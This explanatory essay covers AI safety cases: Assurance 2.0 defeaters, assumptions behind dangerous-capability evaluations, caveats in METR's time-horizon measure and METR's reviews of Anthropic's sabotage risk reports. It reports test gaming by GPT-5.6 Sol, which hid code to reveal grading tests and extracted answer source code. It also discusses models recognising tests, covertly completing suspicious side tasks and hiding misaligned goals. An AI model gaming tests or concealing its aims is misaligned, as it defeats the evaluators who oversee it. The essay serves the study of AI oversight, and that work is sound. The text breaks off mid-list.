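Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot take over a company's computer network by itself, starting from one infected machine and ending with control of every account. As evidence, the developer cites a test in which the model tried 100 times to take over a replica network and failed every time. The developer infers that the model would also fail on a real network. Reviewers then raise a defeater against each part of the argument.

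A reviewer suspects that the replica was faulty and that nobody could have taken it over. This doubt is a defeater because, if correct, it would undermine the evidence. The developer hires a professional tester, who takes over the replica in six hours with the same tools, and the logs show that the model's commands reached the machines. This refutes the defeater, so the claim stands. The doubt and the answer stay in the file so that anyone who later has the same concern can read them.

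Another reviewer points out that the replica had all the latest security updates, and that the model might succeed on a neglected network. The developer removes a year's worth of updates and reruns the test. The model succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts, which rebuts the claim, so the developer narrows it: the model cannot take over a network *whose software is up to date*. But the top claim, that deployment poses no unacceptable risk, relied on the broader version. It is now unsupported unless the developer has a separate argument about companies that are behind on their updates.

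The last defeater is that the model might have succeeded with better tools, which would undercut the inference. The developer tries two more sets of tools, and the model still fails. Nobody can try every set that attackers might build, so the developer can neither refute nor confirm the defeater. The developer records it as a residual doubt, gives the reasons for accepting it, names the manager who accepted it, and promises to repeat the test with new tools every three months.

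*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets engineers accept a flaw as a residual risk only if they judge it suitably insignificant. The doubt about tools may be too significant to accept. Given GPT-4 Turbo's improvement in the Naptime project, a reviewer could reasonably approve the developer's first two answers and reject the third.

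### The rules of Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London and the safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, developed the Assurance 2.0 method. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means engineers must be confident both that the claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change their minds. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can express this confidence, so they assess the positive argument, the search for defeaters and the remaining doubts separately.

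Every claim in the case is true, false or unsupported. A reviewer can attach a doubt as vague as "there is something wrong here" to a claim, which immediately makes that claim and every claim above it unsupported until somebody has investigated. If the investigation confirms an ordinary defeater, the claim remains unsupported rather than false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. (If the replica network had been faulty, the test would have provided no evidence about the model either way.) A claim becomes false only if the defeater is its exact negation or the evidence strongly contradicts it.

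Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, an accepted doubt, or residual risk, counts as a *false* defeater, just as a refuted doubt does, provided that someone has marked and justified it. In the example, the claim about up-to-date networks would change from unsupported to true when the manager signed, although nobody had learned anything new about attackers' tools. Without this rule, no one could ever finish a safety case. But a reader who sees only that the top claim is "true" can't tell whether the developer answered every doubt or accepted some of them, and so also needs the list of residual doubts.

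### From a doubt to a decision

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to their hacking example. They warn that people who write a safety case for their own system want to show that it is safe, and tend to look for supporting evidence. (The official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 criticised its safety case on similar grounds.) They propose appointing opponents to find flaws. The developer first picks a team with varied expertise, which searches its own argument for weaknesses. Colleagues from elsewhere in the company then look for flaws in the argument, followed by outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. The team revises the case after each round.

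Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to cancel out, or at least correct each other substantially. That seems optimistic when one side has the model, the logs and a large staff, and the other has only a document.

Their flow chart and the text around it describe what happens to each defeater:

1. Someone raises a defeater against a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. The affected claim and everything above it become unsupported.
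2. The team builds a small argument for or against the defeater and gathers evidence.
3. If the evidence refutes the defeater, the team can disregard it.
4. If the evidence confirms the defeater, the team must change the argument, the AI system or both.
5. If the investigation settles nothing, the claim remains unsupported.
6. The team may accept a remaining doubt as residual, after assessing how much harm it could lead to and how likely that harm is.

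The case is complete only when the team has dealt with every defeater in one of these ways. Because investigations take time, Barrett and colleagues propose an order for them. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would require the largest changes. The team ranks the rest by a score that is higher when the defeater is more likely to be true, when refuting it would add more confidence, and when investigating it would take less effort.

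For residual doubts, Barrett and colleagues take three categories from Bloomfield and Rushby and add a fourth. The examples in this table are invented.

| Category | What the doubt concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the reasoning is logically coherent | Failure on a replica makes failure on real networks likely but does not guarantee it |
| Evidential | The quality, amount or reliability of evidence | One scoring program marked every test and may have a small, consistent error |
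| Interior | A step that is logically valid but unsound in the setting where people use the system | The seven-day total is right on paper, but the company has no staff on duty at weekends |
| Contextual | Outside events that the developer cannot control | Criminals combine the model with a rival company's more capable one |

The evidential category is narrow because engineers have already weighed the main evidence by this stage. It mostly covers small concerns that affect several items and could add up. Barrett and colleagues describe the contextual category as a conjecture from a preliminary analysis. It overlaps with the others, since an outside event matters only if it undermines some evidence or a step of the reasoning. It may still be useful because it directs attention to what the developer must monitor after release.

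An example from Barrett and colleagues shows how hard it can be to accept a doubt responsibly. The claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within one day faces a strong defeater: past attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks. Barrett and colleagues think the defeater would probably hold up, and they say that if such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove it, the case has failed. To continue the exercise, they assume that only a minor doubt about the speed of detection remains. Assurance 2.0 then requires a risk assessment, so the developer has to estimate the harm from a novel attack that goes unnoticed for more than a day. That estimate is hard to make because nobody can describe novel attacks in advance, which is why Goemans and colleagues had proposed monitoring. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this problem will recur throughout advanced AI. They suggest arguing that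 society could withstand such attacks, but do not develop the idea.

The record of a residual doubt also has to make sense to people who did not help write it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters haphazardly. Some defeaters in the literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard card that records each defeater's status (such as open, mitigated or residual), the reasons for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind it, the expertise of the people who examined it and the risk that remains after any fix.

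One of Gohar and colleagues' sample cards concerns a drone that combines radar, radio signals and cameras to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter as causes, but the proposed fix only stops the camera from pointing too near the sun. The card also records that some airframes cannot use the fix and that a risk of missing other aircraft remains. These entries show that the fix covers only part of the problem, and the card is rightly marked "open". Gohar and colleagues concede that a developer could still fill in cards for minor doubts and leave out the serious ones, which they call "defeater hacking".

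### Assumptions that every evaluation makes

Under Assurance 2.0, a doubt affects the safety case only once somebody has thought of it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) instead starts with ten assumptions that developers make when they argue from test results to safety, three about existing models and seven about future ones. Barnett and Thiergart say the list is not exhaustive. They also assess which assumptions a developer could defend, and here too the answer often depends on whether the threat is misuse or an autonomous model.

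| Models | Assumption | Could a developer justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for autonomous models |
| Existing | A model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous task | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for autonomous models |
| Existing | Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's abilities | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for autonomous models |
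| Future | Evaluators have considered every route to harm open to the next models | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for autonomous models |
| Future | The test tasks are a good measure of the precursor abilities | Similar difficulties as for existing models |
| Future | Dangerous abilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Future | Evaluators have drawn out the precursor abilities | Similar difficulties as for existing models |
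| Future | The precursors appear early enough to give warning | No, because nobody can predict the gap or be sure there is one |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, especially if developers must report honestly |
| Future | Evaluators can forecast abilities accurately | Not yet, because they have no track record |

The second assumption is that success at the test tasks is *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. If the tasks only resemble each other, a model could fail the test and still do the harm by another route. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to rule out other routes that a human attacker would take, but an autonomous model might find routes that no human would.

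Barnett and Thiergart say that a developer that cannot justify an assumption should draw no conclusions about the model's abilities beyond the particular tests. The developer should probably still run the tests, because they can reveal danger, but should not cite them as proof of safety. Barnett and Thiergart also propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications, except where publication would alert attackers to new methods. Outside experts would review them. Regulators could then halt development, and some deployments, if the developer does not list its assumptions or the experts find its justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart would stop development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability.

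By Barnett and Thiergart's own assessment, this rule would have stopped any developer of a high-risk system in 2024 whose safety case against autonomous harm depended on evaluations, because nobody knew how to justify the assumptions. Someone who accepts their table but rejects the rule would have to explain why a developer may proceed with a doubt it cannot resolve. Assurance 2.0 allows this only when the doubt is insignificant, and few people would call a failure to draw out a dangerous ability insignificant. The two approaches differ mainly in who decides. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the judgement to developers and their assessors, while Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to make it and regulators to enforce it.

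### Why nine out of ten is not 90%

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) proposed a simple way to report how far a team has got in resolving its doubts. They trace their approach to the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who held that we gain confidence in a hypothesis by eliminating reasons to doubt it. Safety engineers now call it eliminative argumentation. If a team has identified *n* reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and eliminated *i* of them, its confidence is *i*|*n*, which they read as "i out of n". They stress that it is not a fraction.

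One example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The diagram contains eight doubts, called defeaters, but only six count because the team has replaced two general ones with more specific ones. The team has eliminated four of the six, including the worries that experts had reviewed an old design and that the logs of user errors were inaccurate. It has not yet shown that the test users were typical or that they worked in typical conditions, so confidence in the claim is 4|6.

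Now take a claim with nine of ten defeaters eliminated, and suppose that the claim is true unless some defeater is. Let *q* be the chance that the remaining defeater is true, and *u* the chance that there is a true one nobody has listed. If the two are independent, and the team was right about the other nine, then:

probability that the claim is true = (1 − *q*) × (1 − *u*)

If *q* and *u* are both 1%, the probability is about 98%. If *q* is 50% and *u* is 10%, it is 45%. The count is 9|10 in both cases, because it depends on neither *q* nor *u*. It does depend on how finely the team divides its doubts. If the team splits each of the nine eliminated defeaters into two, the count becomes 18|19 without any new evidence, and someone who misreads it as a fraction would get nearly 95%. A count of 0|10 would mean only that nobody has eliminated a doubt yet, not that the claim is false.

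An actual probability would be more useful but is hard to get. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate one for the seven-day claim, which depends on seven items of evidence and side-claims. They assigned each item an illustrative probability between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these, as if the items were independent, gives 17% for the claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubt about each item. The total is more than 100%, so the claim's guaranteed minimum probability is zero. With multiplication, a 95% probability for the claim would require about 99.3% for each of the seven items, or about 99.95% for each if there were 100.

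The inputs are also questionable. To estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold up, Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play different experts. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%. They changed little when the group repeated the procedure ten times, which shows that it is repeatable but not that it is accurate. Fifty copies of one model are also likely to share its mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) have since presented a simpler method of calculating probabilities in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, but they recommend it only as an additional tool, for purposes such as weighing cost against confidence.

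Goodenough and colleagues defend the count as a record of progress. They say the second number is not very interesting, and that readers should look at the defeaters that remain and decide whether they deserve more work. The scheme also gives evidence, such as a passed test, no value until engineers name the doubt it removes. The count also keeps accepted doubts visible. In the network example, the developer refuted one defeater, dealt with another by narrowing the claim and accepted the last. Assurance 2.0 would call the narrower claim true, but the count would be 2|3.

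People disagree about whether eliminating a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it to its level before anyone raised the doubt. Goodenough and colleagues say it raises confidence, while Barrett and colleagues leave the question open. The answer probably depends on whether the reader had already allowed for the doubt. A reader who knew that the replica network might be faulty should be more confident after the tester's success, but one who had never considered this was too confident before and ends up roughly where they started.

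The count treats every defeater as either eliminated or not, although an investigation often weakens a doubt without removing it. *Certus* (2025), a computer language for assessing confidence in safety arguments, allows for this by treating the credibility of a defeater as a matter of degree. A more serious problem is that a team that lists one easy doubt and eliminates it has a perfect score of 1|1. Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody can list every defeater, but reply that engineers always stop looking at some point and that their method at least lets reviewers see where. Reviewers can then add their own doubts, and the 1|1 might become 1|12. The software company BlackBerry QNX tries to get longer lists from the start. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the engineer who prepares the case to record all her doubts and argue that the system is *unsafe*,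 so that her tendency to look for confirming evidence helps to find flaws.

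## How did published caveats change the reading of METR's time horizon?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has published many reasons to doubt its best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon. They are spread over a paper, a web page and several posts, so readers have to assemble the list themselves. The time horizon expresses what a model can do as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's chart of rising horizons is widely read outside AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors study it for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher scores. Because the chart has so many readers, it is a good test of what published caveats achieve.

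### How METR computes the number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and it defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If a task has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates its length. The AI model then attempts every task, usually six or eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

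METR fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the length of a task, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The fitting program finds the *h* and *β* that best fit the passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply an *h* of about 12 hours and a *β* of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 72-minute task and a 37% chance for a 30-hour one. To get a confidence interval, METR redraws the tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

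METR posts its latest figures on a page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it also corrects common misreadings. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's results for tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

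### The caveats in one table

Three posts from early 2026 contain most of the caveats. On 22 January, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. A week later, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and disclosed that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), published in March, explained a mistake in METR's curve fitting and estimated how much other choices mattered. It also listed five sources of uncertainty and the size of each effect in a table that is close to a register. The table here adds caveats from METR's other publications and what METR did about each.

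| Weakness | Effect on the 50% horizon | What METR did | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few long tasks: five of 228 run 16 hours or longer, and none exceeds 30 | Uncertain in both directions, often by a factor of two; 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | Added 73 tasks, then warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable | January and May 2026 |
| Noisy task lengths: only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times | Probably too high for the best models; a correction might lower it by about 30%, or by anything from 0 to 60% | Left open | January and March 2026 |
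| A fitting mistake made every curve too shallow | Recent values fell by up to 20% after the correction | Fixed | March 2026 |
| Other curves fit about as well | Recent values could be up to 35% lower | Kept the curve and published the alternatives | March 2026 |
| About 15% of the tasks are public, so models might have trained on them | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 without them; usually within 5 to 10% for other models | Kept them; Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them | March 2026 |
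| Choices about whom to time and how to average | Could change it by a factor of more than 1.25, in either direction | Kept the same rules for consistency | January 2026 |
| The tasks are tidier than real work and mostly involve software | Too high for most other work; 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use | Added more open-ended tasks | From March 2025; tasks added November 2026 |
| Some models cheat | 11.3 to over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Normally counts cheating as failure; called none of the Sol figures robust | June 2026 |

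Most of the effects with a known direction suggest that the figures for the best models are too high. Because of the choice of curve, failing short tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people only minutes. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it takes longer to fall to 50%, and there are no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the far end. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

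The effects can also add up, which is easy to miss when a table lists them separately. When METR corrected Claude Opus 4.6's result for noisy task lengths and also left out the public tasks, the horizon fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure and at the bottom of the 95% interval. METR cautions against relying on these adjusted numbers because nobody knows the true task lengths.

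The caveats matter less for claims about the long-run trend, in which horizons have doubled every six or seven months since 2019. METR's January post on limits still defended that trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours in that time, so a twofold error in one model's horizon barely changes the slope. The March correction also makes little difference to the trend, because 20% is about six weeks of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

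The claim that progress has recently accelerated is less secure. When METR changed the tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR researcher Tom Cunningham also pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in estimating how long they take people would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

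### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it had tested before release. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it scored such attempts.

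| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Nobody knows how the model would have done on those tasks if it had not cheated. Counting the attempts as failures means assuming it could not have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes means assuming it could. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

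METR said that none of the three was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had used a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (75 to 350 minutes) as part of its argument that the model posed little risk. The caveat therefore changed the evidence METR relied on for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its conclusion was again reassuring.

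The replacement evidence also has weaknesses. A long-term trend shows where a new model would normally fall, so it cannot rule out that this one is an exception. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer, whose legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR said it had not changed any conclusions because of their review, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

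Press reports on GPT-5.6 Sol kept the warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the numbers barely usable. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* put the problem in their headlines, and the Transformer article also explained what METR lost by discarding attempts. METR probably made this easy by giving the three numbers together and endorsing none of them, so journalists had no single figure to copy.

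### Readers who changed their conclusions and readers who didn't

The uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6 was easier to overlook. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the interval, 5 to 66 hours, by hovering over a dot on METR's chart. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reasoned from it that the model was clearly better than earlier ones but nobody could say by how much. The headline figure of 12 hours was twice the previous leader's and seemed to show that progress was accelerating, but he left open whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. This is the clearest case of an outside reader whose conclusion depended on a caveat.

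Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, quoted the same interval but came to a different conclusion. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned that she did not take the number literally, because METR had few long tasks and had often guessed their lengths. She still judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The interval alone supports that judgment only weakly, because its lower end of 5.3 hours is the same as METR's central estimate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Her judgment gets some support from METR's point that comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than their separate intervals suggest, since models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks.

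Other readers accepted that single values were imprecise and relied on the trend. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argued that policymakers should watch the slope, and that it does not matter whether the true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. METR's January author also considers the slope more important than any one model's horizon. Fox also argued that the evidence suggests acceleration since 2024, but that claim is sensitive to the choice of tasks and their estimated lengths. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, treated the faster growth estimate as the most relevant news for people who follow AI. The models had not changed between the earlier estimate and this one, and METR attributed the difference mainly to its new tasks and to chance.

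Some readers misunderstood the definition as well as missing the caveats. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, said the chart shows how long AI can keep working before it makes mistakes. METR rejects the first half of this in its answers to common questions, and the second half is wrong because a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. METR may be partly to blame for such misreadings. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the technical paper for its warnings, but complained that METR's blog and tweets had left them out. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus also records a claim then circulating on social media that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks of over an hour.

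### Objections that METR had already made

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its time horizon chart, at the limit of what its tasks could measure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the alarm that followed, saying that 50% success is a low bar, that the chart covers only software tasks, and that it does not show whether a model is reliable. METR had said much the same. In its January post on limits, it noted that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that it could not measure a 99% horizon without far more tasks. Marcus had long been sceptical of the technology, so the caveats probably supported a view he already held.

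The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that the new model had "broken" the graph, meaning that nobody could measure the limits of AI any longer. Marcus replied that the existing tasks still leave plenty of room if the model must succeed 80% of the time. He has a point, because the 80% horizon is much shorter and METR has more tasks of that length. But the 80% figure isn't an independent check, because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve. METR also found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% figure.

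In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin credits METR's paper with listing ways in which its tasks are unrealistic, such as automatic scoring and the absence of other people or agents to deal with. He says METR was less open about having timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its authors' peers. On its web page, METR now describes the contractors it timed as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended leading universities. This only partly answers Witkin's objection, because the page omits how many contractors there were and how METR found them.

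How hard METR's human testers tried also matters. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, as the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. In a discussion of the post, its author notes that METR had acknowledged giving its testers fairly weak incentives. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon under this definition would be only 35.9 minutes. The same acknowledged weakness can therefore matter far more under one definition of the horizon than under another.

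Critics have sometimes missed tests that METR had already run. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models with obvious differences in ability. It includes a correction, added after a commenter pointed out that METR had tried two companies' own coding software, Claude Code and Codex, and found no difference. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original collection had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, all with published topics, so a developer could inflate its score even unintentionally. METR's later comparison of public and private tasks only partly answers this objection, because a developer can train a model on similar problems without seeing the private ones.

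The caveat about tidy tasks proved the most important for anyone using the chart to judge AI's effect on research. METR had stated the direction of the error from the start, but not its size for research inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's coding agents succeed on 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on real work. Months earlier, METR had measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

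Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to estimate an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave values 33 and 41 times as long. He acknowledged that METR knew its contractors were slower than experts in a particular field, perhaps by a factor of ten, which would explain much of the gap but not all. The extrapolation also widens the gap, since the last measured value on his chart, four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is 15 times the OpenAI figure rather than 33.

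By then METR had begun to measure the weakness it had previously only described. In September METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with just five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to judge. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change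 and said much more work was needed.

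## How have outside reviewers used a developer's stated weaknesses?

People who read METR's chart had to judge it from what METR had published, but METR has had more information when judging other people's claims. Since 2025 it has reviewed the safety claims in Anthropic's risk reports, which argue how large the risk from the company's models is and set out the evidence. Anthropic showed METR unpublished evidence and answered its questions. METR accepted the main conclusion in all three of its reviews, but it added weaknesses that Anthropic had not stated, and in the third it found that the report's own evidence did not establish the conclusion. In 2026 a different team reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, almost entirely from the published paper, and was much less forgiving of the doubts the company had admitted.

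### What METR added to Anthropic's reports

Two METR reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A third, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers the danger that a model could take over scientific research, including AI research.

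| | Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Automated research, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field is very low |
| METR's access | Full report, draft of an internal review, sample test data, written answers, talks with staff | Full report, draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Unpublished supplement with the questions of a staff survey, an internal review and some monitoring results |
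| Weaknesses Anthropic had stated | Only moderate confidence that the model lacks dangerous goals; the general arguments are not enough alone | The model is better than earlier ones at quietly doing suspicious side tasks when told to | Five of 16 staff first gave a less reassuring answer; such surveys will become more ambiguous |
| Weaknesses METR added | The model may recognise tests; nobody explained how hard two kinds of sabotage would be | The model may recognise tests; little evidence limits what it can do | The survey is too coarse and leading; partial automation could also be dangerous |
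| METR's verdict | Agrees | Agrees, with several weak subclaims | Agrees, but the report's evidence is inadequate |

No decision depended on the pilot report, because Opus 4 had not reached the level of ability at which Anthropic's policy would require one (Anthropic, 2025). Part of Anthropic's argument relied on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but objected that Anthropic had not specified how complex a task had to be for this to hold. Recognising a test might be too simple a task for the claim to cover. Anthropic's tests of the model's goals would then be less trustworthy than the report suggested, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Two of the three significant issues METR raised stemmed from this omission.

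One of METR's minor complaints was that it could not tell which pieces of evidence mattered most, and it asked Anthropic to identify those whose failure would change the conclusion. This complaint applies to any list of weaknesses. A register records this information in its "claim affected" field, but a long report can omit it without anyone noticing.

In the second report, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when testers explicitly told it to. Anthropic called this concerning but did not think it undermined the other conclusions, and it treated the score as roughly the best the model could do. METR disagreed that the score was near the model's limit, since more training might raise it. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological faults and that the model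 had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. Admitting an error can therefore reduce a reader's trust in other results, even when the correction makes the model look safer.

Anthropic had also listed the claims that must stay true for its assessment to cover later models. Because the list was written down, METR was able to propose another claim, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one did, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's, Anthropic's argument that sabotage inside other AI companies is unlikely would be much weaker.

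METR's larger objections to the second report concerned how Anthropic had assessed the model's goals and the limits of its abilities. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how often the model recognised them as tests. It claimed that its training did not encourage dangerous goals and that its efforts to give the model an honest character had largely worked. METR countered with examples of clearly misaligned behaviour from testing inside and outside the company. It did not regard these as strong signs of a hidden aim, but nobody had explored why they happened. Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities was a small staff survey, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

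METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but wrote in a post about the review that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents (METR, 2026). By May it was relying substantially on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use arrives only after release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model. To judge whether Anthropic's argument would have justified the release, a reader has to look at METR's criticisms rather than its agreement with the conclusion.

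### "Sufficient" information and insufficient evidence

METR rates these questions separately for each major claim. Under "analytical rigor", it asks whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about the strength of the evidence. Under "adequacy of information", it asks whether the developer has explained the evidence clearly or has left ambiguities that it could easily resolve by sharing more. Finally, METR rates its agreement with the claim, also considering evidence from outside the report.

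The separate heading for information helps a developer know what to do next. The developer may be able to supply missing information by sending a file, while flawed reasoning may need a new argument or experiment. In the pilot, for example, METR filed Anthropic's unexplained estimate of how hard it would be to sabotage safety research under adequacy of information, because Anthropic presumably had some basis for the estimate but had not shown it. METR filed the vague claim about complex tasks under rigour.

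However, a reader who looked only at the table of ratings might think that Anthropic had proved its case. In the updated review of May 2026, METR rated the information behind Anthropic's main conclusion "sufficient" and also wrote that the evidence was inadequate to establish that conclusion. These statements are compatible because the rating means only that METR found no important fault in how Anthropic presented the evidence it had.

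The severity labels also need careful interpretation. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but leaves the report's key conclusion standing, and "critical" if it is likely to affect that conclusion. It called no issue critical in any of the three reviews. But in May METR added that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it, even though the flaws in Anthropic's argument would have been the same. The label therefore measures how much a flaw changes METR's own final view, and a developer could get milder labels for the same argument just because its model had behaved well in public.

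### Four tests of a redaction

Some missing evidence exists but the public can't see it. Before publishing its reports, Anthropic removed passages and asked METR to comment on the cuts in the first two. METR applied four tests:

- *Scope.* What kinds of information did the developer remove, and how much?
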